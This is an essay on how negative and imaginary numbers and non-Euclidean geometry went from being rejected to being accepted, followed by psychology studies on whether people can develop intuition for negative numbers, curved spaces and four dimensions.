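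Mumford argues that negative numbers were resisted both because Euclid's geometry had no place for them and because anyone who accepted −1 soon had to face its square root. Albrecht Heeffer, in *Historical objections against the number line*, attributes the difficulty to symbolic reasoning, which requires trusting rules for signs without asking what the signs stand for. He also sets a stricter standard for acceptance. In his view, an Italian merchant who reads −30 as a debt of 30 has eliminated the negative number rather than accepted it. The same caution applies to the Chinese gains and losses, but it applies less well to Brahmagupta, who gave rules for multiplying two negatives, an operation that makes no sense for debts.

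Multiplying negative numbers was the hard part. In 1344 an Italian teacher, Maestro Dardi, argued that since 8 × 8 = 64, (10 − 2) × (10 − 2) must also be 64. Multiplying out gives 100 − 20 − 20, which is 60, plus the product of −2 and −2, so that product must be +4. Cardano later replied that the 4 is just an area. If you subtract two 10 × 2 strips from a 10 × 10 square, you subtract their 2 × 2 overlap twice, so you have to add it back once. You don't have to multiply two negative numbers to do this. Cardano was right that Dardi had simply assumed that the ordinary rules for multiplying out brackets apply to −2 on its own, which was the point in dispute.

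Antoine Arnauld, a French philosopher and theologian, published a puzzle about negative numbers in 1667. By the rule of signs, 1/(−1) and (−1)/1 both equal −1, so 1 is to −1 as −1 is to 1. But 1 is greater than −1, so the ratio of the greater number to the smaller equals the ratio of the smaller to the greater. This is impossible with positive numbers such as 3 and 2, because 3/2 is more than 1 and 2/3 is less than 1.

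Leibniz conceded in 1712 that the difficulty was real but recommended calculating with the symbols anyway. John Wallis had argued in 1656 that a positive number divided by a negative one is greater than infinity. He reasoned that the fractions 1/3, 1/2, 1/1 and 1/0 grow as the denominator shrinks, so 1/(−1) should be larger still. The French mathematician Jean d'Alembert used similar fractions to argue that negative numbers are not always less than zero, since one can also reach them by passing through infinity.

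Restricting Arnauld's principle to positive numbers resolves the problem. If a > b and both are positive, then a/b > b/a. The proof divides by positive numbers, which preserves order, whereas dividing by a negative number reverses it. So mathematicians could keep the rule of signs if they gave up a principle about proportion that had never failed before.

Wallis also gave Europe its first number line with negatives on it, in 1685. A man who walks forward 5 yards and back 8 has advanced −3 yards. According to Mumford, mathematicians on the Continent widely accepted negative numbers after Wallis and Newton, but the dispute in England lasted about 150 years more. Maseres held that a minus sign means subtraction from something larger, so −5 alone has no meaning. He thought that saying −5 times −5 is 25 was either a roundabout way of saying that 5 times 5 is 25 or nonsense. Modern textbooks give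 x² + 2x = 15 the roots 3 and −5, but Maseres accepted only 3 and assigned the 5 to a different equation, x² − 2x = 15. Frend complained in 1796 that people who need metaphors to explain a science have probably not thought about it accurately.

The number line did not resolve these objections, because it makes adding negatives easy to picture but doesn't show what it would mean to multiply one negative by another. Wallis explained this reasonably: multiplying by −2 means taking something away twice, and taking away a lack of something supplies it. But Newton's textbook still defined negative quantities as "less than nothing", which was what Maseres could not make sense of. As late as 1843 Augustus De Morgan, Frend's son-in-law and a far better mathematician, wrote that every attempt at a theory of negative numbers had lacked a rational explanation.

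### Imaginary numbers

The squares of positive and negative numbers are all positive, so no number on the number line can be the square root of −1. This mattered little for quadratic equations. Cardano asked how to divide 10 into two parts whose product is 40, found 5 + √−15 and 5 − √−15, and called the result "as refined as it is useless". Two parts of 10 can multiply to at most 25, so the sensible answer is that it can't be done.

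Cubic equations were harder to dismiss. Take x³ = 15x + 4, which has the solution 4, since 64 = 60 + 4. Cardano's method starts by writing x as a sum, u + v. Cubing gives

x³ = 3uv·x + (u³ + v³).

This matches the equation if uv = 5 and u³ + v³ = 4. Then u³ and v³ have the sum 4 and the product 125, so they are the two roots of t² − 4t + 125 = 0, which are 2 ± √−121. Cardano's formula therefore gives

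x = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121).

Here nobody could say that the equation had no solution. In his *Algebra* of 1572, Rafael Bombelli, an engineer from Bologna, supposed that the cube roots might have the form a + √−b and a − √−b, and worked out rules for calculating with them. Write i for √−1, so that i² = −1 and √−121 = 11i. Then

(2 + i)³ = 8 + 12i + 6i² + i³ = 8 + 12i − 6 − i = 2 + 11i.

So one cube root is 2 + i. The same calculation gives 2 − i for the other, and their sum is 4. Bombelli admitted that the idea had long seemed to him to rest on sophistry.

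Bombelli's method was no help in finding x. To take the cube root, he had to find a and b by solving a² + b = 5 and a³ − 3ab = 2. Eliminating b leaves 4a³ − 15a = 2, and substituting x = 2a turns this back into the equation he started with. He could take the cube root only because a = 2 is easy to guess. His method was useful for showing that the formula was right after all. Anyone who just wanted the answer could soon do without imaginary numbers, because François Viète showed in 1593 how to solve such cubics by dividing an angle into three equal parts.

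Imaginary numbers became much more useful in the eighteenth century. Leonhard Euler and others used them to derive facts about ordinary angles and integrals, often in a line or two. Yet Euler called them impossible numbers in his 1770 textbook. Mathematicians could use them skillfully and check many of the results by other means, but they could not say what these numbers were.

Caspar Wessel, a Norwegian surveyor, presented the answer to the Danish academy in 1797. Jean-Robert Argand, an amateur mathematician in Paris, arrived at it independently in 1806. They drew the number a + bi as an arrow in the plane, going a units across and b units up. Adding two numbers means putting their arrows end to end. Multiplying them means multiplying the arrows' lengths and adding the angles they make with the positive horizontal axis.

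Multiplying by −1 then turns an arrow through half a circle. Multiplying by i twice must have the same effect, because i² = −1, so multiplying by i once is a quarter turn. This matches the algebra: i(3 + i) = −1 + 3i, which takes the point (3, 1) to (−1, 3), a quarter turn counterclockwise. i is not on the number line, so it can exist even though, as the old objection held, no number on the line has the square −1. The picture also explains why a negative times a negative is positive, since two half turns bring an arrow back to where it started.

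An interpretation, in this sense, is a familiar structure in which the terms of a strange theory have meanings that make its statements true. A good one also explains things. The arrow for 2 + 11i has length √125 and makes an angle of about 79.7 degrees. One cube root therefore has length √5 and a third of that angle, about 26.6 degrees, which makes it the arrow for 2 + i. So when Bombelli took a cube root and Viète divided an angle by three, they were performing the same operation. The plane also shows why the cubic has three solutions. Adding a third or two thirds of a full turn to the smaller angle gives two more cube roots of 2 + 11i, and these give the solutions −2 − √3 and −2 + √3.

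Hardly anyone read Wessel's paper for nearly a century, and Argand's pamphlet had only somewhat more readers. Most mathematicians took notice after Carl Friedrich Gauss, who had much more authority, published the same interpretation in 1831. Gauss blamed some of the trouble on vocabulary. He thought people would have found nothing obscure in 1, −1 and √−1 if they had called them the direct, inverse and lateral units. In the 1830s, William Rowan Hamilton removed the square root from the definition. He defined complex numbers as pairs of ordinary numbers, with the product of (a, b) and (c, d) equal to (ac − bd, ad + bc). Anyone who accepts ordinary numbers can check that (0, 1) times itself is (−1, 0).

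### Keeping the old rules

In 1830 the Cambridge mathematician George Peacock tried to explain why the suspect calculations had worked. He conceded to Maseres and Frend that in what he called arithmetical algebra, where letters stand for ordinary quantities, a − b has a meaning only if a is greater than b. But one can also set up a symbolical algebra, in which the same rules hold for all values of the letters, and ask afterward what the symbols could mean. Peacock called this the principle of the permanence of equivalent forms. In 1867 the German mathematician Hermann Hankel restated it as a guide for extending number systems, saying that new numbers should be defined so that the familiar laws of arithmetic still hold as far as possible.

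The rule of signs shows how the principle works. We want anything times 0 to be 0, and we want to go on multiplying out brackets. Then

0 = (−1) × 0 = (−1) × (1 + (−1)) = −1 + (−1)(−1),

so (−1)(−1) has to be 1. This is Dardi's argument again, but Cardano's objection no longer applies. Nobody claims to have discovered that the product is 1. It is the only definition that keeps those laws. Exponents work similarly. If 9^m × 9^n is always to equal 9^(m+n), then 9^½ times itself must be 9, so 9^½ can only be 3 or −3, and mathematicians choose 3.

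It is a guide rather than a proof, because every extension of the number system breaks some rules. Arnauld's principle fails for negative numbers. Complex numbers lose the usual ordering, because the square of i would be positive whether i were positive or negative, but i² = −1. The rule √a × √b = √(ab) also fails, since √−1 × √−1 is −1 and not √1. Euler applied a formula for infinite sums beyond the values for which it holds and concluded that 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + … = −1. Augustin-Louis Cauchy later insisted that mathematicians state where such formulas are valid. In 1843 Hamilton gave up the rule that ab = ba to get quaternions, numbers with three different square roots of −1 as units. Hankel proved that no system made by adding further units to the complex numbers can keep all the ordinary laws.

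### Whether use came before meaning

A common account is that mathematicians first used the new numbers because they worked and only later found out what they meant. The dates give this account mixed support. "Accepted" here means that most mathematicians in a given place treated the new numbers as numbers, and whether they did is a matter of judgment.

| Numbers | First use | Accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
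| Irrational | Proof that √2 is not a fraction, 5th century BCE | About 1600 in practice; exact definition in 1872 | About 2,000 years |
| Negative, in China and India | By the 1st century CE | By 628 at the latest | No sign of long resistance |
| Negative, in Europe | 1202, as debts | About 1700 on the Continent, 1840s in Britain | 500 to 650 years |
| Imaginary | 1545 | 1830s and 1840s | About 300 years |

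Imaginary numbers fit the account best, since 225 years passed between Bombelli's calculation and Wessel's plane. Cauchy developed much of the calculus of complex numbers, yet even in 1847, after Wessel, Argand and Gauss had all published, he wrote that he did not know what √−1 signified. Physicists later found a use for complex numbers in quantum theory that nobody in the 1840s could have foreseen.

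Eudoxus gave irrational ratios an exact meaning some 1,900 years before Europeans routinely calculated with them as numbers. Negative numbers had a meaning from the start, as losses or debts. Leonardo of Pisa (Fibonacci) used this meaning in 1202, when a problem about three men sharing money gave the third man −30 pounds. He explained that the man had put in 30 pounds of his own. Only the product of two negatives was used for centuries without a clear meaning, much as children recite number words before they know what the words mean.

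Notation and tools seem to have mattered more than either use or meaning alone. With rods of two colors, a Chinese official could record a loss as easily as a gain, and his method of solving equations constantly required him to do so. Cardano could have used debts in the same way, but he wrote his equations out in words and had a separate method for each case. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of notation, because Cardano also had to meet Euclid's standards and the Chinese did not.

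### How people handle these numbers now

Adults still process negative numbers more slowly than positive ones, according to *Space and Size Associations for Negative Numbers*. Psychologists disagree about what people do in that extra time. People might use a mental number line that continues to the left of zero, or they might think of the positive number and apply a rule about the sign.

Varma and Schwartz (2011), in *The mental representation of integers*, timed people as they chose the larger or smaller of two numbers. With positive numbers, people are faster when the numbers are far apart, so 4 and 8 are easier than 4 and 6. But adults were faster on −1 and 2 than on −1 and 7. Neither of two simple explanations fits this result. If adults used the rule that positive beats negative, both pairs should take equally long, and if they looked along a number line, −1 and 7 should be faster. Varma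 and Schwartz propose that adults represent the negative numbers as a mirror image of the positive ones, which adds symmetry about zero to the line they already had.

Sixth-graders did not show the effect and seemed to use rules. On this account, people begin with rules for symbols and later develop something like a sense of the numbers. *Zero as a semantic boundary* (Leibovich-Raveh and Mireb-Geraisy, 2026) mentions a study consistent with this, in which pupils aged 10 to 13 who had a good grasp of zero as the point of symmetry were also more fluent at arithmetic with negative numbers. This doesn't show which ability led to the other.

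Mende, Shaki and Fischer (2018), in a commentary on *The mental representation of integers*, object that nearly all such experiments put numbers on the left and right of a screen or had people press left and right keys, which could make people think of a line or encourage special strategies. Two of them had tried a task with one button and one item on the screen at a time, in which people had to respond, for instance, if a number was smaller than −5 or a car faced left. The results favored a line that extends to the left of zero. Mende and colleagues thought this settled the matter, but in later experiments with 199 people, which used arrows or rectangles in place of cars, the results depended on the task. *Below zero?* reports that with rectangles of different sizes, people treated −4 to −1 as small, as if they were ignoring the sign. The review *Flexibility in Abstract Thought* concludes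 that people have several ways of representing negative numbers and switch between them.

People can compare irrational numbers such as √5 and √7 without any sense of how large either is, because they only need to compare 5 and 7. *How the Abstract Becomes Concrete* (2018) suggests they do roughly this. In *Mental representations and processing of radical expressions*, 80 participants were slower with roots than with whole numbers, but faster when both roots equalled whole numbers, as with √9 and √16.

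Obersteiner and Hofreiter asked 45 graduate students, researchers and professors, nearly all of them in mathematics, to choose the larger of two roots, such as ∛20 and ⁴√82. Participants were right 97 percent of the time when they could use the shortcut of comparing the numbers under the root signs and the degrees of the roots. That shortcut doesn't work for pairs like ∛20 and ⁴√82, where the larger root has both the larger number under the sign and the higher degree. On these pairs, they took 7.5 seconds on average and were right only 52 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They may have overestimated how much a higher root shrinks a number. More practice might help, since even mathematicians rarely need to compare such roots by eye. Although the participants could define irrational numbers and prove theorems about them, they had almost no intuitive understanding of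 how large a root like ⁴√82 is.

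## How did non-Euclidean geometry go from absurd to ordinary?

Non-Euclidean geometry was harder to accept than imaginary numbers. Mathematicians could accept imaginary numbers and keep nearly everything they believed about ordinary numbers, but non-Euclidean geometry contradicts what Euclid said about straight lines.

Euclid's *Elements*, from about 300 BCE, starts from five postulates. Most are simple, such as the postulate that you can draw a straight line between any two points. The fifth, called the parallel postulate, is that two lines that lean toward each other even slightly will meet if you extend them far enough. Given Euclid's other assumptions, this is equivalent to saying that through any point not on a line, you can draw exactly one line that never meets the first. Pythagoras's theorem and the rule that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees both depend on this postulate.

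Hardly anyone doubted Euclid's parallel postulate, but many people thought it needed a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nineteenth Century Geometry* explains that the postulate isn't self-evident, because a hyperbola keeps getting closer to its asymptote without ever reaching it, and two straight lines might do the same. Wallis derived the postulate by assuming that figures of different sizes can have the same shape, but that assumption needs a proof just as much.

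In 1781 Immanuel Kant gave philosophers a reason to think that no alternative to Euclid's geometry was possible. He held that space is the form in which the human mind arranges whatever it perceives, so we can know in advance that everything we see will obey Euclid. He granted that logic alone does not guarantee this, since the concept of two straight lines enclosing a figure contains no contradiction, but he thought that nobody could construct such a figure in space. If he was right, no possible experience would fit a rival geometry, whereas we can at least imagine a wrong estimate of the distance to the moon being correct.

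By the 1870s, most mathematicians accepted that non-Euclidean geometry was consistent, and after 1915 most physicists accepted that it might describe physical space. Whether people can picture it is still in doubt.

### Correct theorems from attempts at refutation

Girolamo Saccheri, an Italian Jesuit, tried in 1733 to prove Euclid's parallel postulate by assuming it was false and looking for a contradiction. He drew a base with two equal sides perpendicular to it and joined their tops. The two upper angles must be equal, and under Euclid's postulate they are right angles. Saccheri ruled out obtuse angles fairly easily, using the assumption that lines are infinitely long. When he assumed the angles were acute, he derived many strange results, including triangles whose angles add up to less than 180 degrees. He declared one result "repugnant to the nature of the straight line". But his idea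 of that nature came from Euclid, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so he had assumed what he wanted to prove. Many of his strange results were correct theorems of non-Euclidean geometry.

Johann Heinrich Lambert went further in the 1760s and did not claim to have found a contradiction. He showed that in the acute case the shortfall from 180 degrees is proportional to the triangle's area. Larger triangles therefore have smaller angle sums, and no two triangles can have the same shape but different sizes. On an ordinary sphere of radius R, the angles add up to more than 180 degrees, and a triangle's area is R² times the excess (in radians). Replacing R with R√−1 changes R² to −R² and turns the excess into a shortfall. Lambert speculated that the acute case might hold on a sphere of imaginary radius, but imaginary numbers were themselves poorly understood in his day. He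 left the work unpublished.

### Publication and neglect

Gauss had been working on the subject since the 1790s and came to believe that the new geometry was consistent. He kept quiet because he feared what he called the Boeotians, a Greek byword for dullards. *The Frege–Hilbert controversy in context* (Rohr, 2023) quotes an 1830 letter in which Gauss disagreed with Kant. He wrote that number is a product of our minds, but that space also has a reality outside them, and we cannot fully prescribe its laws in advance.

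Nikolai Lobachevsky in Kazan published first, in 1829, and the Hungarian János Bolyai followed in 1832. Instead of looking for a contradiction, both men built a geometry on the assumption that the postulate is false. Take a point at distance d from a line and draw lines through it at different angles to the perpendicular. Those at small angles meet the original line, and those at large enough angles miss it. For Euclid the dividing angle is always 90 degrees. In the new geometry it is smaller and depends on the distance. In suitable units, the dividing angle μ satisfies

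tan(μ/2) = e^(−d).

At a distance of 0.01 units, μ is 89.4 degrees, which is hard to distinguish from Euclid's 90. At 0.88 units it is 45 degrees, so two lines at right angles to each other can both pass through the point and miss the original line. The new geometry thus resembles Euclid's for small enough figures, and nobody knew how long the unit might be in miles. Lobachevsky tried to find out from the angles of triangles formed by stars, but the result was inconclusive.

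Hardly anyone noticed non-Euclidean geometry for more than thirty years after it was first published. Lobachevsky's first account was in Russian, and Bolyai's was an appendix to his father's textbook. Gauss told Bolyai's father that he could not praise the work without praising himself, and he said nothing in public. Interest grew in the 1860s, when Gauss's letters appeared in print after his death. Rohr, following the mathematician Felix Klein, credits the new geometry's wide acceptance among mathematicians to Gauss's authority, which had also helped the complex plane gain acceptance.

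Readers also had good reason to hesitate, since the next theorem might contain the contradiction Saccheri had been looking for. Lobachevsky argued that it would not, because his formulas matched those of ordinary trigonometry on a sphere. But his argument gave readers no familiar structure in which to find his lines and triangles.

### What Beltrami, Klein and Poincaré did

In 1868 the Italian mathematician Eugenio Beltrami supplied one. He interpreted the new plane as a surface that curves like a saddle by the same amount everywhere, and a "straight line" as the path of a thread stretched tight along it. The physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, in *The Origin and Meaning of Geometrical Axioms* (1876), compared one such surface to a champagne glass with an endlessly tapering stem. In ordinary space, such a surface always comes to a sharp edge, so it represents only part of the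 plane. Beltrami also mapped the whole plane into the inside of a circle, where each "line" is a chord. Any two points lie on exactly one chord, as Euclid requires of lines, but through a point not on a given chord you can draw many chords that don't meet it inside the circle.

Distances in this disc can't be the usual ones, because the lines have to be infinitely long. In 1871 Klein showed how to get the right ones from projective geometry, the study of what stays the same when one projects a figure from one plane to another. To find the distance between P and Q, extend their chord until it meets the circle at A, beyond P, and at B, beyond Q. The distance is

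½ ln[(AQ × PB) / (AP × QB)].

As Q approaches the circle, QB shrinks to zero and the distance grows without limit. Klein called Lobachevsky's geometry hyperbolic. He found that replacing the circle with other kinds of conic gave Euclid's geometry and a third geometry with no parallels, which made Euclid's one of three closely related systems.

In the 1880s Henri Poincaré used another of Beltrami's maps, now called the Poincaré disc. A "line" in the disc is either a diameter or a circular arc that meets the edge at right angles. The arcs look bent, but angles have their ordinary size. Poincaré had been studying a new class of functions and realized that their symmetries were the rigid motions of the hyperbolic plane, so the geometry helped with a problem unrelated to parallels.

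Maps like these prove relative consistency, which means that one theory is free of contradiction if another is. Replacing "line" with "chord" and "distance" with Klein's formula turns each of Lobachevsky's axioms into a true Euclidean statement about a disc. Each step of a proof stays valid under this translation, so a contradiction derived from Lobachevsky's axioms would become a contradiction in Euclid's geometry. If Euclid's geometry is consistent, nobody can prove the parallel postulate from the other axioms, because they all hold in the disc and the postulate fails there. The translation also works in the other direction. Three-dimensional hyperbolic space contains a curved surface, the horosphere, on which Euclid's plane geometry holds exactly, so a contradiction in Euclid's geometry would also produce one in hyperbolic geometry.

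### Measuring in the Poincaré disc

Take a disc of radius 1. A short step of length s, at distance r from the center, counts as 2s/(1 − r²). At the center a step counts double, and at r = 0.99 it counts about a hundredfold. Adding up the steps from the center outward gives a distance of

ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

This is the standard version, with curvature −1. The table gives each point's distance from the center and the circumference of the circle through that point, drawn around the same center.

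| Position r on the map | Distance from center | Circumference | Circumference if space were flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 8.4 | 6.9 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 59.5 | 18.5 |
| 0.99 | 5.29 | 625 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 7.60 | 6,280 | 47.8 |

In the hyperbolic plane with curvature −1, a circle of radius R has circumference 2π sinh R, where sinh R = (e^R − e^(−R))/2. A circle of radius 5 has a circumference of about 466, compared with 31.4 in Euclidean geometry, and each further unit of radius multiplies the circumference by about 2.7. At a radius of 0.1, the hyperbolic and Euclidean circumferences differ by less than 0.2 percent.

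All this room would change how people travel. Suppose two towns lie at r = 0.9 in directions at right angles. Each is 2.94 from the center. By the Pythagorean theorem they should be 4.16 apart, but the shortest path between them is 5.20 long. The route through the center is 5.89, so the direct route saves little. The triangle formed by the towns and the center has angles of 90, 6 and 6 degrees. Anyone can now check these figures with a calculator and explain them from the map, so working mastery and explanatory understanding don't depend on being able to imagine living there.

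### People who held out

The interpretations did not persuade everyone that the new geometry described space. Hermann Lotze, a philosopher at Göttingen, called the geometry one huge coherent error and argued that only things in space can be curved, not space itself. Klein recalled that Lotze's influence made the subject hard to discuss there in the 1870s.

Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, had studied at Göttingen and knew the mathematics well. In an unpublished note he wrote that only one of the two geometries could be true, and that if it was Euclid's, the other belonged with alchemy and astrology. Yet in 1884 he had written that one can deny an axiom of geometry without contradicting oneself. Rohr therefore thinks that Frege accepted the new geometry as mathematics and only denied that it was true. Frege also objected that the maps show ordinary curves and label them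 straight. Tappenden (2000), in *Frege on Axioms, Indirect Proof, and Independence Arguments in Geometry*, quotes him saying in 1914 that he could not help accepting the parallel postulate as long as he understood "straight line" as he did. His point about meaning is reasonable, but it doesn't settle which lines light rays follow.

The later philosopher Michael Dummett read Frege as saying that we can conceive that Euclid's axioms are false but can't imagine what that would be like. Shipley (2015), in *Frege on the Foundation of Geometry in Intuition*, doubts that this was quite Frege's view, since Frege thought that even the meanings of geometrical words depend on intuition. The distinction is still useful here, because the disc let people conceive that the axioms are false but didn't let them imagine it.

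Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll, claimed that nobody can know how lines behave at infinity, as the University of Maryland Libraries' *Math and Photography* notes. He looked instead for an axiom about figures one can see whole. In 1888 he proposed that a regular hexagon inscribed in a circle is always larger than any one of the pieces left between its sides and the circle. By the 1895 edition of his *Curiosa Mathematica, Part I*, he needed only a square. The axiom looks obvious in any drawing, but in the hyperbolic plane it holds only for circles of radius up to about 2.2. A circle of radius 5 contains a square of area 6.2, and each of the four leftover pieces has an area of about 113. If the unit were a light-year, the axiom would have held for every circle Dodgson had ever seen. He later learned some non-Euclidean geometry but never gave up the postulate,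 according to Scientific American's *The Math Wars, Lewis Carroll Style*.

### Whether space obeys it

Measuring space is less simple than Lobachevsky had hoped. Helmholtz imagined a man measuring himself with a ruler in front of a convex mirror. As the man walks away, his reflection shrinks, but so does the reflected ruler, so both count the same number of centimeters. Neither could convince the other that his own world was the undistorted one. Poincaré concluded that the choice of geometry is a convention. If the angles of a triangle between stars did not add up to 180 degrees, we could keep Euclid's geometry and say that light bends, and he expected scientists to do that.

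Physicists eventually chose to describe space as curved. In 1854 Bernhard Riemann had described spaces whose curvature varies from place to place, and in 1915 Albert Einstein made this geometry the core of general relativity, in which matter curves space and time. The theory predicted that starlight passing close to the sun would shift by 1.75 arcseconds, about half of it because space there is curved. Astronomers measured a shift close to this value during the eclipse of 1919. Physicists can still rewrite the theory with flat space and distorted rulers, but few see a reason to.

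This did not exactly prove Lobachevsky right, because his space has the same negative curvature everywhere. *Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments* (McAvan and McNamara, 2026) notes that Euclidean geometry seems to fit the universe well on the largest scales. But physicists now regard that as a measured result, and Kant had thought it impossible to determine the geometry of space by measurement.

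### Whether anyone can picture it

Helmholtz thought we could learn to see hyperbolic space. He defined picturing something as being able to imagine the whole series of sense impressions one would have of it, and he worked out what a visitor to hyperbolic space would see. If the curvature made the most distant objects seem 100 feet away, an object actually 100 feet away would seem 76 feet away. Objects would appear to grow as the visitor approached them and shrink behind him. Concave spectacles for short-sightedness have much the same effect, and new wearers judge distances correctly again within hours. Helmholtz inferred that hyperbolic space would also soon stop seeming strange, so Euclid's axioms can't be built into perception. However, he thought we cannot picture a fourth dimension at all.

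The comparison with spectacles is weaker than it looks, because someone with new glasses is adjusting to a flat world that she can still judge correctly by touch and by walking. She ends up with the geometry she started with, whereas the visitor to hyperbolic space would have to learn a new one.

People can hold models of pieces of the hyperbolic plane. In 1997 Daina Taimina, a mathematician at Cornell, began to crochet them for her students. If every row has six stitches for each five in the row before, the edge after 20 rows is about 38 times its original length, and the fabric ruffles because the edge is too long to lie flat. Students can fold the fabric to make straight lines and see several of them pass through one point without meeting a given line. The evidence that these models help students comes mostly from teachers' experience.

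Virtual reality can put people inside a non-Euclidean space, whereas they can only look at a crocheted surface from outside. *Illustrations of non-Euclidean geometry in virtual reality* (2020) recommends it for university teaching for that reason. In *Non-euclidean virtual reality II*, Hart and Hawksley (2017) built a world that is hyperbolic horizontally and ordinary vertically, so that the virtual floor stays level with the real one. They believed that direct experience would give people a better feel for such spaces, but did not test this.

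In *Human navigation in curved spaces*, Widdowson and Wang (2021) had 24 people travel along two sides of a triangle in a flat, hyperbolic or spherical virtual world and then point back to the start. In the spherical world, people pointed an average of 65 degrees away from the start, but only 27 degrees away from where it would have been in flat space. In the hyperbolic world these averages were 8 and 6 degrees, which is much weaker evidence that people were treating the space as flat. Another 12 people explored the spherical world for five minutes before the task. Even after more than half an hour there, their average response was 28 degrees from the correct direction and within 2 degrees of the direction that would be correct in flat space.

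Helmholtz could reply that they needed more time, and that they moved by pressing a button and so learned nothing from walking. *Cognitive Maps for a Non-Euclidean Environment* (Kim and Doeller, 2024) answers part of this objection. Its 20 participants walked on a treadmill to explore a small virtual planet, which they knew was round, and practiced finding animals on it. On a sphere, someone who walks from the pole to the equator, turns right and walks the same distance again must turn 90 degrees to head home. On flat ground, the turn would be 135 degrees. In such triangle tasks, participants turned as if the ground were flat. The nine who knew that triangles have larger angles on a sphere showed this tendency as strongly as the rest.

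They still found hidden animals much better than chance, perhaps by joining small flat maps. *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments* (Muryy and Glennerster, 2021) likewise reported that people usually took the shortest route through physically impossible mazes, although an earlier study had shown that people point inaccurately in them. In *Mind-Bending Geometry* (2023), adults shown pictures of a sphere could pick the more efficient path even when it looked curved and the wrong one looked straight. So people can learn to get around in a non-Euclidean space and judge some things about it correctly, while their sense of direction stays Euclidean.

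Nobody has yet tested people after months of practice. Widdowson and Wang suspect that people would need diagrams and analogies as well as exposure. They knew exactly how their spaces worked, but had trouble understanding what they saw in them until they drew diagrams and worked out the mathematics.

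## Can people gain intuition for four dimensions, or for thousands?

Helmholtz thought that people could learn to picture hyperbolic space but never a fourth dimension. Describing one with algebra is much easier, because each dimension adds only one more number to a point's position. A point on a page needs two coordinates, a point in a room needs three, and a point in four-dimensional space needs four, (x, y, z, w). The fourth number doesn't have to represent time or anything else in the physical world.

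Length and angle carry over by formula. By Pythagoras's theorem, an arrow has length √(x² + y²) on a page and √(x² + y² + z²) in a room, so in n dimensions mathematicians define its length as the square root of the sum of all n squares. The angle θ between two arrows a and b comes from

cos θ = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b).

In an n-dimensional cube with edges of length 1, one edge runs from the origin to (1, 0, …, 0), and the long diagonal runs from the origin to (1, 1, …, 1) and has length √n. The angle θ between them satisfies cos θ = 1/√n, so it is 45 degrees in a square, 54.7 degrees in a cube and exactly 60 degrees in a four-dimensional cube, or hypercube. A student can learn to calculate these angles in an afternoon and still be unable to picture a hypercube.

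### Hinton's cubes

*Higher Dimensional Graphics* (2021) points out that every way of showing four-dimensional objects visually has to leave out dimensions. One way is to show slices. When a ball passes through the flat world of Edwin Abbott's 1884 novel *Flatland*, the inhabitants see a circle that grows and then shrinks. Similarly, a hypercube passing corner first through our space would start as a point and grow into a tetrahedron, which would lose its corners until it became an octahedron. The same shapes would then follow in reverse.

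Charles Howard Hinton, a British mathematics teacher, thought that people could learn to put such slices together in their minds. He divided a hypercube into 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 smaller ones and represented it with three blocks of 27 colored cubes, one block for each slice. Learners memorized which colors were neighbors, including neighbors in different blocks, and then rearranged the cubes to show the hypercube after a turn. In *The fourth dimension* (1904), Hinton recalled Plato's story of Socrates leading a slave to a theorem by asking questions. Hinton wondered whether close attention to four-dimensional facts would awaken a latent ability in the same way.

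His best pupil was Alicia Boole Stott, a daughter of the logician George Boole. She was about eighteen when she first saw the cubes, and she had no formal training in mathematics. She found for herself that four dimensions allow exactly six regular solids, and she built cardboard models of their sections. She reasoned from how the pieces fit together, without using coordinates. If you slice a corner off a cube, you get a triangle, because three squares meet there. In the four-dimensional solid with the most pieces, twenty tetrahedra meet at every corner, so slicing off a corner gives an icosahedron, a shape with twenty triangular faces.

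In the 1890s Boole Stott learned that the Dutch mathematician Pieter Schoute had calculated the middle sections of these solids. She sent him photographs of her models, which matched his results. The match is better evidence than most reports of four-dimensional intuition, because Schoute had worked out the answers by another method. But she was one exceptional person, and we can't tell from her results whether she pictured whole solids or only reasoned very well about their parts.

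### Experiments on four-dimensional perception

In *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans* (2008), Aflalo and Graziano had five adults practice four-dimensional mazes on their own computers. Each maze was a corridor with four straight stretches and three right-angle bends. One bend went left or right, one went up or down, and one went in the fourth dimension, whose two directions the researchers called hot and cold. The screen showed the corridor in perspective, with things on the hot side in red and things on the cold side in blue. At the far end, players had to turn to face the hidden starting point, and the program told them how many degrees off they were.

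Random pointing gives an average error of 90 degrees. A player with perfect three-dimensional skills who ignored one of the four stretches would average 28 degrees. Four of the five players did better than that, with average errors of 7.6 to 16.8 degrees over their last ten mazes. They had spent about 1.5 to 5.5 hours in four-dimensional mazes over several weeks. The fifth player finished at 28.1 degrees.

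Aflalo and Graziano argue that no simple trick explains these scores. Every turn changes where the earlier stretches lie relative to the player, so the player must track how all four dimensions mix. But *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces* (Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh, 2020) reports an objection by the psychologist Ranxiao Frances Wang that people could solve the task with algebra.

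A player could do fairly well with a method simpler than algebra. If you walk forward, turn left and walk on, your starting point is behind you and to the left. If you then turn up, and later turn hot, the starting point ends up behind, left, up and hot. Each bend goes into a new dimension, so it doesn't change the directions you have already noted. A player could remember the three turns, ignore how long the stretches were, and aim evenly between the four directions. Her average error would be about 12 to 15 degrees, provided she made only the turns that the bends required. Three of the four successful players did no better than this. The fourth, at 7.6 degrees, probably took the lengths into account, but she could have done so by counting.

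Nobody knows whether the players used this rule, but they could easily have found it because they saw their score after every maze. The Cognitive NeuroSystems Lab's *4D* describes earlier maze tests at the University of California, Irvine. Everyone in those tests improved, but only two people learned to handle every kind of four-dimensional rotation.

In a 2009 experiment by Michael Ambinder, Wang and colleagues, four adults in virtual reality watched irregular four-dimensional tetrahedra slice by slice and judged the distance between two corners or the size of an angle. They received no feedback, which made tricks harder to discover. According to Ogmen and colleagues, the true values accounted for 29 to 81 percent of the variation in the answers, depending on the person and the task. Ambinder and colleagues thought that the participants had used primitive, short-lived visual images rather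 than algebra.

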